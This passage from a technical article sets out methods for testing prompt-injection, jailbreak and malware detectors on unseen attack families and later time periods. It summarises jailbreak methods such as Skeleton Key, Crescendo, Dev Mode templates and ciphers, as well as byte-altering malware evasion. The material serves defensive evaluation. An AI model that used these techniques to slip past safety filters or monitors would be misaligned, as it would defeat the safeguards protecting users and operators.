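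Grouping did little to expose this. When Kale and Vishwanath held out whole applications, with none of their tools, data or tasks in the training set, the seven numbers still gave an AUC of 0.91 to 0.96. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 only when they compared each attack with the same point in the same conversation without the injection. At their default threshold, the usual detectors flagged a median of 80% of these harmless versions in familiar applications and 70% in new ones. AgentDojo also reuses one attacker account in each application, such as a single bank account number for every fraudulent transfer, so a detector can learn to recognise the account instead of the attack.

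## Holding out a whole attack family or dataset

When developers can't tell from the text which attacks are related, they can hold out everything from one origin. Leave-one-family-out and leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) both work this way.

### The procedure

Suppose the company with the email assistant has K attack families and several sources of ordinary mail. Leave-one-family-out then works like this:

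1. Write down the families, and the rule that assigns attacks to them, before training anything.
2. Remove family i from both the training and the validation data. Remove one source of benign mail too, so that the benign test items are also new.
3. Fit the detector on the rest, and use only the rest to choose features, settings and threshold. (To favour choices that generalise, hold out a second family for this step.)
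4. Test on family i and the removed benign mail. Record the share of attacks caught and the false positive rate.
5. Repeat for every family, and report all K results with the number of items in each.

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) holds out a whole dataset instead of an attack family. Some datasets contain only attacks or only benign text, so they yield only one of the two rates.

The company will probably release a detector trained on all K families rather than any of the K detectors it tests this way. The scores therefore measure the training method rather than the released detector, and Hoeffding's bound for a fixed classifier doesn't apply to the released detector. The difference is probably small with 30 families, because each tested detector lacks only one of them, but with four families each lacks a quarter.

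### What counts as a family

How researchers group attacks determines how new the test attacks are. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, divide jailbreaks into wrappers, which put a harmful request unchanged into a template, and re-writers, which paraphrase it. Their defence adjusts a language model's internal features as it answers. It learns the adjustment by comparing the same request with and without a wrapper, so it can't train on re-writers. They trained it on five wrappers and held out six re-writers and a sixth wrapper, Few Shot JSON, which they considered the "most structurally distinct". They also tested on new harmful requests, so the split is grouped by both attack and request.

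The choice of held-out wrapper matters because two of the five training wrappers are versions of one template, Dev Mode, and holding out either one would have tested very little. Five of the six re-writers also come from a single method, which rephrases requests persuasively, and they differ only in the kind of persuasion. The seven held-out attacks therefore represent about three methods.

The same jailbreaks could also be grouped by generating program, attacker's goal or source dataset. Datasets are the easiest unit because every row is already labelled with its source, but that label isn't always a reliable boundary. The collections that Kadali and Papalexakis used overlap, for example. Datasets also differ in length, language and formatting, so leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing measures the effect of these differences as well as the effect of new attacks.

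### Cross-validation against LODO

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation to 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections in emails and tool outputs, and attempts to extract a password. Fomin merged two password datasets that share a system prompt, which left 17 to hold out. The classifier is a logistic regression on a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally) at the end of the user's message.

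| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, so one of that row's figures must be slightly off. On Llama-3.1-8B, the benign prompt scored higher than the malicious one in 0.4% of random pairs under cross-validation and in 8.8% under LODO.

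Six of the datasets have official test sets, which were no harder than cross-validation, with an AUC of 0.997. Accuracy on Mosscap, a collection of password attacks, was 99.5% on the official test set but 79.4% when Fomin held out the whole dataset. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on the jayavibhav dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on SafeGuard. These gaps are approximate because the two tests use different samples from each dataset.

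Each LODO AUC pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. This mismatch could account for part of the fall in AUC, but it can't explain the falls in accuracy within single datasets, so most of the effect is probably real. Fomin also chose which layer of the Gemma and Qwen models to read by its LODO accuracy. This used the held-out datasets for tuning, which step 3 is meant to prevent, and probably made the LODO results for those models slightly too high.

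### Why the scores fall

Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier that recognises one of them can infer the label from that alone. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Using the same activations, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It reached 96.6% using the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

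Single-class datasets aren't the whole explanation. On five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower under LODO than under cross-validation. (This excludes BIPIA, a set of indirect injections that is 95% malicious. Including it raises the gap to 41.1 points.)

To find the features responsible, Fomin defined a measure called *coefficient retention*. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out. Then

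rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

A feature whose weight is 2.0 in the full classifier, and 1.9, 1.8 and 0.1 when each of three datasets is left out, has a retention of 0.05 (0.1 divided by 2.0). Its usefulness depends almost entirely on the third dataset. Fomin called features with a retention below 0.5 shortcuts. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The cutoff is arbitrary, and the Llama share falls to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Still, measuring retention reveals shortcuts that would be missed by only comparing how often features are active on malicious and benign prompts. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts looked like good evidence of an attack because they were active at least one and a half times as often on malicious prompts.

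Deleting all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carry much the same information. Fomin accordingly doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven attempts to close it also failed:

| Attempted fix | Change in overall LODO score, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise features from which a second network can name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
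| Weight prompts by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Give malicious and benign prompts equal weight | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

The second fix is the most informative. It led to a loss of 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, which suggests that what identifies a dataset partly overlaps with what identifies an attack. This makes sense for InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs, because an instruction inside a tool's output is both typical of that dataset and what makes the text an attack. Accuracy on InjecAgent fell by 34.4 points, while accuracy on LLMail, a set of email injections, rose by 21.4. Fomin tuned these methods only moderately, so a better version of one might still help.

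### Limits of LODO

Fomin states several limits. LODO measures a fixed change in the data, and a classifier with a small gap may still fail against an attacker who tries to evade it. The result also depends on which datasets are included. If they were all made in similar ways, LODO will understate the drop in performance in real use, and if they are unlike real traffic, it could understate or overstate the drop. The classifier also requires access to activations, which customers of closed models don't have.

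Fomin also held out whole categories of data. Accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench, the two lists of harmful requests, was 71.1% when each was held out alone but only 44.6% when both were, so training on each list must have helped the detector with the other. For jailbreaks and for indirect injections, holding out the whole category changed accuracy by only about one point. Holding out a single dataset is the right way to test whether a detector will recognise another collection of a familiar kind of attack, while holding out a category is the right way to test whether it will recognise an unfamiliar kind.

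A developer can run a similar test on a finished product without retraining it. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) took three released prompt-injection detectors, set each one's threshold using the benign prompts of one dataset, and kept that threshold for the other datasets. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the dataset. They gave the missed attacks an average attack probability of at most 1%, so these were not near misses. This isn't strictly LODO, because the vendors chose the training data, and a low miss rate may only mean that a vendor had trained on similar data.

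### A near-perfect score on unseen families

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, report almost no loss on unseen families. Their system, AdvGuard, monitors a whole session for attempts to extract an assistant's system prompt. It turns each query into a vector and links it to the most similar earlier query, provided the similarity is above a threshold. An attacker who keeps rewording one question therefore produces a growing cluster. A statistical test picks out unusually heavy clusters, and a small neural network classifies these by the pattern and strength of the links. (A separate classifier checks the text of single queries.)

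In the leave-one-family-out test, Nayan and colleagues held out each of four published attack methods in turn. The network detected 100% of the clusters from three of them and 99.9% from the fourth, with no false positives. Each test had about 2,000 clusters, half of them malicious.

This test was probably easy. All four methods have the same goal and produce many similar queries. Their wording differs, but the network receives only links and similarities, and the four families may look almost identical in those. The statistical test alone caught every attack in three streams of ordinary conversation. The network mainly reduced false alarms, for example from 6.70% to 3.18% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

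In the main results, where Nayan and colleagues mixed attack queries into benign traffic, AdvGuard's recall was as low as 91.14% in some settings. It scored higher on unseen families, which should be the harder test, probably because that test used ready-made, balanced clusters. They also didn't hold out any source of benign prompts, so although the test produced no false positives, AdvGuard may still flag, for example, someone who spends an hour rewording a cover letter.

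A harder test would hold out attacks whose queries form a different pattern, or no cluster at all. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that the system is less sensitive when query styles are very diverse, and they exclude attackers who use several accounts. They did test AdvGuard on jailbreaks, where it caught 93.65% with a false positive rate of 10.11%. I would give this result little weight, because a standard detector used for comparison reportedly flagged 99% of the benign prompts and 11% of the jailbreaks, which looks as if the labels were swapped.

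*AttentionSwitch*, a defence that rescales some of a language model's attention heads, has a similar result.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports that the defence rejected 96.44% of attacks on average after training on plain harmful requests with no jailbreaks, and 96.58% after training on three attack families. All these training sets contain harmful requests, and the defence may only need to recognise the request to reject an attack. If so, a new jailbreak template is hardly a new attack family for this defence, but a request in a form the model rarely sees might be.

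### Variants of known strategies

A variant of an attack the defender has already seen is a narrower kind of novelty. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how well a defender can block a jailbreak strategy after observing only a few examples of it. Their in-distribution test used the same strategy as the examples, and their out-of-distribution test used a variant of it. The examples and the two tests used different harmful requests.

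| Strategy | Version in the examples | Held-out variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model refines the prompt repeatedly | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Request inside a LaTeX table or Python script | Request inside an unfinished paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also asks for an affirmative opening |
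| Many-shot | Many examples of a model complying | More examples |
| Crescendo | Conversation that gradually approaches the topic | The same, with encoded messages |
| Cipher | Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Morse code |

In the best of their five methods, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a guard model on benign prompts and up to 1,000 imitations for each attack strategy, written by a language model. After a single example of each strategy, the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell more than 240-fold on the in-distribution test and more than 15-fold on the variants. Filters made of text patterns also did well on the in-distribution test but lost much more of their effect on the variants, so the in-distribution test alone would have made the two methods look more alike than they are.

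The guard model had an example of each of the six strategies, so neither test measures how well it would handle a seventh. This fits the method's purpose, which is to respond to a new attack after somebody has noticed it. Peng and colleagues point out that the method may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can do great damage.

Developers have since built on the idea. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted the framework in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, and shows that attackers can corrupt the update step. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a system that learns from the attacks it encounters in use. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes one that searches for new jailbreak datasets and papers on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly. A public dataset may stop being held out from such a defence soon after its release.

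*What Victims Take Away* (2026) reports results from live play, where people attack one another's defences with prompt injections. After a successful attack, later attacks from the same family succeeded against that defender 52% of the time before the defender changed anything and 22% afterwards, a 2.4-fold reduction. Where the defender made no change, the figure was 55%. Against other defenders, the same families succeeded 25% of the time in the first period and 26% in the second. Peng and colleagues' benchmark had a much larger reduction on its variants, 15-fold. The before and after figures from live play pool different incidents, and the two settings differ in many ways. One difference is that live attackers can keep revising their attacks, which a fixed set of variants can't reproduce.

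### The weakest family

The lowest score across families is usually more relevant than the average, which describes an attacker who picks a family at random. Real attackers can try several and keep the one that works. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out results for Llama-3.1-8B, the average accuracy over the 17 datasets is 80.6%, but the classifier caught only 42.8% of the requests in HarmBench. That average includes five benign datasets. Over the six datasets that contain only attacks, the average is 73.2%.

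The worst fold has to contain attacks that serve the attacker's purpose. A safety-trained model would refuse many of HarmBench's requests, and they don't help an attacker who wants an email assistant to forward invoices. For that attacker, the weak point is BIPIA, at 63.1%. The weak point also varies by model. The classifier caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B, so developers can't rely on somebody else's list of hard families.

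Low scores on small folds need care, because the lowest of many noisy scores is often low by chance. HarmBench has 400 prompts, so its score has a 95% margin of about 5 points and is clearly bad. A fold of 19 prompts, the smallest in *Beyond AUROC*, can have a margin of 22 points.

Trying to improve detection of the family a detector misses most can reduce detection of others. One detector in *Beyond AUROC* compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 benign and malicious examples. On Llama-3, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts, it caught 74% of attacks on average over twelve families but only 0.2% of one family, SAA, which appends an optimised suffix. Replacing 200 of the malicious examples with ones resembling SAA raised detection of SAA to 100%, but the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change made detection of SAA worse and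 reduced the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. After such a change, a developer should rerun every fold and can no longer count the targeted family as unseen.

### How many families a test needs

Prompts from one family tend to succeed or fail together, so each additional one provides less information than the last. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same family. It is 0 if the family makes no difference, and 1 if the detector always catches all of a family or none of it. With K families of m prompts each, the effective sample size is

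n_eff = K·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 20 families of 500 prompts and ρ = 0.3, the denominator is 150.7, so the 10,000 prompts give about as much information as 66 independent ones. At a miss rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error is almost 10 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for 10,000 independent prompts.

Writing more prompts for the same families hardly helps, since n_eff cannot exceed K/ρ, which is 67 here. Ten prompts from each of the 20 families give an n_eff of 54. Ten prompts from each of 40 families, 400 in all, give an n_eff of 108, which is higher than that of the original 10,000 prompts.

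A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. The spread of recall across Fomin's six all-malicious datasets implies a value of roughly 0.2, and the spread across the twelve families for the Llama-3 detector in *Beyond AUROC* implies about 0.4. Fomin's 95% interval for the LODO AUC on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.911 to 0.915, treats the 105,000 prompts as independent, so it describes the uncertainty for these 17 datasets. The uncertainty about an eighteenth is far larger. *Beyond AUROC* likewise states that its own intervals don't cover unseen jailbreak strategies.

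A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Say that a detector fails on a family if it catches less than some minimum share, fixed in advance, and let p be the share of all families on which it fails. The probability of seeing no failures in K randomly drawn families is (1 − p)^K. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

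p = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

With 12 families and no failures, the failure rate p can still be as high as 22%. With the four families in AdvGuard's test, it can be as high as 53%, however many clusters each family contributes. To lower that limit to 5%, a developer needs 59 families without a failure. Related families provide less evidence than unrelated ones. The twelve in *Beyond AUROC* include three versions of one persuasion method and two methods in which a language model refines the prompt. Counting each group once leaves nine families, which would only rule out a failure rate above 28% if none failed.

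Even these limits hold only if future families resemble a random draw from the same pool as the tested ones. Researchers tend to publish attacks that worked on the models of their time, and benchmark builders select from those. Assogba and colleagues, for example, kept only jailbreaks that succeeded at least 30% of the time on some model they studied. Future attackers will select differently, because they can try their ideas on the released detector and keep whatever gets past it. Suppose a detector fails on 1% of possible families. A random draw of 12 would include at least one of these about 11% of the time, but an attacker who tries 300 has a 95% chance of finding one, and can then use it for every attack.

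## Splitting by time

Holding out a family shows how well a detector recognises unfamiliar attacks, but not how many of next year's attacks will be unfamiliar. Suppose the email company's detector catches 98% of injections from known families and 40% of those from new ones. If one injection in ten comes from a new family, it will catch 92% overall. If half come from new families, it will catch 69%.

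A temporal holdout tests a defence on the mixture of mail that arrives after its training period. For example, a company could train on mail from January to August and test on mail from September to December. The test mail would contain old attacks still in use, variants of them, new attack families, and any changes in ordinary business mail, all in the proportions in which they arrived. The company only needs to know when each message arrived and doesn't have to sort attacks into families.

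When the score falls after a time split, the cause may be new families or changes in old ones. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) separates these causes by splitting one data set in three ways. The data set contains 875,951 connections recorded over ten days on a test network, and the classifiers labelled each connection as benign or as one of 14 kinds of attack. Their macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, was about 0.8 with a random split. It was about the same when they trained on the earliest 60% of every class and tested on the rest, so the known attacks had hardly changed. With a single cut in time across all the data, it was 0.02. The network's operators had run different attacks on different days, and seven kinds appeared only after the cut.

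Part of that collapse is unavoidable, because a classifier cannot predict a class missing from its training data. Staging the attacks over ten days also exaggerates the problem, since few real networks face half their attack types for the first time in one week. But the comparison shows that a time split can be very easy or very hard, depending on which attack families first appear after the cut.

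### Three conditions for a fair split

The usual rules for splitting malware data by time come from Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*. They took 129,728 Android apps, dated January 2014 to December 2016, from a public archive called AndroZoo. For labels they used VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. An app counted as malware if at least four products flagged it and as benign if none did. (They left out the apps in between, about 13% of the archive.) They trained classifiers on the apps from 2014 and tested them on each month of 2015 and 2016, under three conditions:

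1. Every training app is older than every test app. Earlier researchers had already proposed this one.
2. Within each test period, the malware and the benign apps have the same range of dates. Otherwise a classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by whether they use a recently added Android function.
3. The share of malware in the test data matches the share in actual use. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10%. The share in the training data is free, and developers can tune it.

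The table gives F1 scores for two published classifiers, with 10% malware in both the training and the test data. DREBIN is a linear support vector machine that uses features such as the permissions an app requests. MaMaDroid is a random forest that uses patterns in the order of an app's function calls.

| Split | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Test apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
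| Malware and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three conditions met | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Cross-validation lets a classifier train on samples of nearly every malware family in the data, including families that first appeared in late 2016. A classifier released at the start of 2015 would have had no samples of those later families. The mistake in the third row of the table is easy to make, because the test malware there is newer than the training malware. MaMaDroid's score was still twice as high there as in the fair test.

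The third condition matters just as much. With 90% malware in the training and test data, DREBIN and MaMaDroid had F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96 even though the split respected time. F1 combines recall, which doesn't depend on the share of malware, with precision, which rises when there are fewer benign apps to flag by mistake. A program that flags every app it receives has an F1 of 0.95 on such a test, so 0.94 and 0.96 are no sign of skill. With 10% malware, the same program has an F1 of 0.18. MaMaDroid's best published score, 0.99, came from a test with 86% malware. (Prompt injections are probably much rarer than 10% of email, which lowers precision further.)

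### Scoring decay

To compare classifiers that get worse at different speeds, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate a score for each month and take the area under the resulting curve. If there are N test periods and f(k) is the score in period k, the area under time is

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)] / 2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1

Suppose a detector's F1 is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.45, and their mean, 0.68, is the normalised area under the curve. A detector with a steady F1 of 0.68 has the same area, so one should also look at the curve, particularly its end, which is the best guide to the fifth month.

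Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) object that the area ignores how many files each period contains. *EXE-Bench*, their comparison of 30 Windows malware detectors, instead weights each period's F1 by its share of the files. If the four months in the example had 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 and 7,000 files, the weighted score would be 0.38. This is the better measure if the counts reflect how many files users encounter, but often they reflect the collector's effort. For example, Pendlebury and colleagues had fewer apps for the last three months of 2016 only because AndroZoo had gathered fewer by then. Equal weights make more sense in such a case.

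The fair test also changed which classifier looked best. MaMaDroid had the best published score. In cross-validation with 10% malware, DREBIN was about level with a neural network that uses DREBIN's features. Over the 24 months after training, the network had the largest area, 0.64, compared with 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. But DREBIN did better than the network in the first few months, so a developer who retrains every quarter might reasonably prefer DREBIN.

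The test should also follow the planned update schedule. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained DREBIN every month after labelling the 1% of new apps whose classifications were least certain. This took 709 labels over two years and raised the area from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 new apps raised it to 0.82. A test of a fixed classifier would badly underrate a product that is updated monthly.

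### Four years instead of two

In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) doubled the data to 259,230 apps and the test period to four years. They dropped MaMaDroid and compared DREBIN with the neural network, DeepDrebin, after cutting both down to the 10,000 most useful features. These are the areas under time, based on F1:

| Test period | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
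| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All four years | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The network's advantage came from a single year, and Kan and colleagues no longer consider the network more robust over time. A developer who splits the data at one date sees only one version of the future, however many apps it contains. The months after that date also share the same new families, so they aren't independent. A developer with enough history can move the split forward, retrain, and test again to see how much the result depends on the date.

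Taking malware and benign apps from different periods, which violates the second condition, raised DREBIN's score in the original study but lowered it in the extended data set, where the F1 was 0.30 compared with 0.47 in the fair test. Mismatched dates can therefore make the score too high or too low. Kan and colleagues also applied their method to Windows programs and PDF files and found less drift there, so one cannot assume that other kinds of attack would show the same fall from 0.91 to 0.58.

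### Recent malware, and files that antivirus products missed

EMBER2024 (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent large data set with a built-in time split. It covers 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. Each file is dated by its first submission to VirusTotal. The training data are the 2,626,000 files from the first 52 weeks, starting in September 2023, and the test data are the 606,000 files from the next 12 weeks. A baseline classifier made of decision trees caught 94.5% of the test malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Joyce and colleagues conclude that their features hold up against several weeks of drift.

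That seems right, but the test is fairly easy. Twelve weeks is short compared with the two and four years of the Android studies. Joyce and colleagues also removed near-duplicates only within the same week, by computing a hash that is similar for similar files and skipping any file whose hash was too close to that of one already chosen for that week. A program from the last training week can therefore have a near-copy in the first test week. Near-copies belong in a test of what share of next quarter's malware the classifier will catch, because real malware also comes back with small changes, but they make the 94.5% poor evidence of how well it catches malware unlike any it was trained on.

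To test detection of new families, Joyce and colleagues selected 2,709 test files from 75 families with no labelled members in the training data and combined them with all the benign test files. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 0.90, compared with 0.997 for the full test. Some of this drop occurred because malware made up half of the full test but less than 1% of this one, which lowers precision even if new families are no harder to detect.

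EMBER2024 also has a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files. None of VirusTotal's roughly 70 antivirus products flagged these files when they were first submitted, but at least five did in a scan 30 or more days later. The baseline's AUC was 0.954 on the challenge files and 0.997 on the ordinary test, and these figures can be compared because AUC doesn't depend on the share of malware. They mean that the baseline scored a benign file as more suspicious than a malicious one in 4.6% of random pairs with the challenge files, compared with 0.3% in the ordinary test.

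The challenge set is valuable because real attackers made these files and real products missed them, but it isn't a temporal holdout. The files come from all 64 weeks, so about four-fifths date from the training period if they are evenly spread. Joyce and colleagues kept near-duplicates of a challenge file out of the training and test data only if they came from the same week as that file. A file that every product missed in March may therefore have a near-copy in the training data from April, when the products could detect it. The benign files in the comparison come only from the last 12 weeks, which also breaks the second condition of *TESSERACT*.

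A stricter test would use only the challenge files from the last 12 weeks, probably around 1,200, and drop those with a near-duplicate in any training week. The released data include the dates and hashes needed to do this.

### Jailbreaks in 2023

Timestamped attacks on language models are harder to get, because the companies that run chatbots rarely publish their traffic. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on the first month's data to detect jailbreaks, then left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

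They then tried weekly *self-training*. Each week, the current detector labels the new prompts, and a new detector trains on all the prompts so far as if those labels were correct. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, self-training caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the fixed detector. Having people label every prompt every week did no better than self-training.

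Self-training works only while the current detector can label most new jailbreaks correctly. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month and retrained monthly, the detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, about the same as a fixed detector. The weekly version caught 12% of GCG attacks and 9% of AutoDAN attacks, two kinds of machine-generated attack that don't occur in the data. A separate monitor, which tries a suspicious prompt with ten other harmful requests and counts the kinds of harmful answer that result, caught 59% and 40%.

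The timeline is partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where people voted for the ones that worked. Because nobody knows how often people used each template on a given day, Piet and colleagues drew ten jailbreaks per day, choosing half the time in proportion to each template's votes so far and otherwise in proportion to how fast it was gaining votes. They filled the templates with harmful requests from other collections. The remaining 900 or so are dated prompts from online forums and similar sites, most of which also needed a request added. Since votes build up over months, the slow drift that self-training depends on may partly result from this sampling rule.

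Popular templates also stay in the data after the first month, filled with new requests, so the 5.5% averages over templates the detector had trained on and templates it hadn't. If, hypothetically, a quarter of the late-2023 jailbreaks used new templates and the detector caught all the others, it would have missed 22% of the jailbreaks with new templates. A company that wants both numbers can split by time first and then report known and new templates separately.

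### Wrong dates and late labels

Every Windows program contains a compilation time, but malware authors can forge it. Ponte and colleagues had to use these times to sort a collection of programs from 2019 to 2022, after discarding impossible values. They would have preferred VirusTotal's dates, but VirusTotal had only a third of the programs. For 45% of the samples they considered, the first submission to VirusTotal was later than the date on which the whole collection was supposedly complete.

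The best detectors' scores went up and down over those years instead of falling steadily, and Ponte and colleagues name forged dates as one possible reason. If old files carry recent dates, the later test periods contain files that are too easy, and decay looks slower than it is. The date a scanning service first received a file is safer, because the file's author cannot backdate it. Pendlebury and colleagues compared the dates of 25,000 of their apps with VirusTotal's, and they always matched.

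Labels can also arrive long after the files. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset at the end of 2016 because earlier research had found that antivirus verdicts settle after about a year. Late verdicts are the most accurate, so they are the right ones for scoring a test, but using them in training is a form of leakage. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues looked up each file again at least 90 days after its first submission and labelled it by the latest verdicts. Files from the last training weeks therefore have labels that were not available at the split date. A stricter test would train on the verdicts available on that date and use later ones only for scoring. The thousands of files in the challenge set show that early and late verdicts can differ.

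### Pretraining on later text

If a detector is built from a language model, the model's pretraining data may include text from the test period. Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, nine months after the last prompt in JailbreaksOverTime, so its pretraining data could include the 2023 jailbreaks and discussions of them. If text that was unavailable to a detector built in March 2023 helped the "fixed" detector on later months, the rise to 5.5% understates the drift.

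Research on forecasting with language models has examined this problem more closely. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) distinguishes between the cutoff date for information a forecast may use and the later date when the model's training data end. Text written between those dates reflects how events turned out, so a model can learn the answer to a test question without training on the question itself. Similarly, training on a blog post that explains a new jailbreak template could help a detector recognise prompts it has never processed.

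Even without such hints, a model does better on text from around its own training period. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares models pretrained on text from different years. Let L(s, t) be the loss on text from year t of a model pretrained on text from year s. The excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

In all three text collections studied, it grew smoothly with the number of years between s and t, and it grew more when the training text was older than the test text. A deployed detector is always trained on text older than the text it classifies, but a detector backtested with a recent base model often isn't.

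Some remedies from forecasting don't transfer well. *TEMPO* (2026) compares telling a model to ignore later information, filtering its answers, and fine-tuning it to respect the cutoff. It measures how many claims in the model's answers draw on later information, but a detector that outputs only a score makes no claims to check. Another remedy is to pretrain a model from scratch on older text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) discards every text dated after the cutoff from both pretraining and instruction tuning. But dated collections can still contain later material. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that sometimes writes "Digitized by Google".

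For most developers, the simplest choice is a split date after the base model's training data ends. The test period will then be short if the model is new, and an older model may make a worse detector. Either drawback is better than a long test period that the base model's training data already covers.

### Responses to the old defence

Even with correct dates, labels and pretraining, a temporal holdout doesn't include the attackers' response to the new detector, f. In the invented example from the first section, the company's mail from September to December came from people who were trying to get past the older filter, g. The holdout would therefore show the rise from 7% to 11% but not the further rise to 40%.

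Past data contain plenty of adaptation, but the attackers were all adapting to the defences of their time. Malware authors changed their programs because antivirus products had caught the previous versions, and users looked for new jailbreaks when the old ones stopped working. Evasion sometimes worked for a while, as it did for the files in EMBER2024's challenge set.

Attackers' past behaviour against the deployed detector, g, is a better guide to how they will respond to a new detector, f, when the two are similar. If f is g with three more months of training data, attackers will probably try much the same things against it, and the speed at which g got worse is a reasonable guide. If f works differently, past data can be misleading. For example, many malware authors compress or encrypt their programs ("packing") to hide the code from products that search for known patterns. A new detector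 could learn to recognise the packing itself and score well in every past month. Once it was widely used, malware authors would have a new reason to change how they pack.

The labels have the same limitation. Antivirus products supplied them in both the Android data and EMBER2024, so malware that no product ever recognised is labelled benign. The most successful past evasions are therefore missing from the malicious test files, and if a new detector catches one, the test counts the detection as a false positive.

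In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte and colleagues tested the same malware detectors over time and against attacks that alter or add bytes without breaking the program. The robustness score, which has a maximum of 1, summarises the share of altered malware that a detector still catches as the changes get larger.

| Detector | F1 at release | Weighted F1, 2019–2022 | Robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT (decision trees, hand-built features) | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
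| NGramConv (neural network, raw bytes) | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| BBDnn (neural network, raw bytes) | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MalConv (neural network, raw bytes) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

NGramConv held up slightly better than BBDnn over the years, but it failed almost completely against the attacks, while BBDnn did well. BBDnn may have been partly lucky. It reads only about the first 100 kilobytes of a file, so it may have missed some of the added bytes, and an attacker who knew this could put them within that range. The decision trees were best on both measures, so resistance to drift and resistance to attack can go together. But a developer with only the temporal scores could not have known that NGramConv was so easy to evade.

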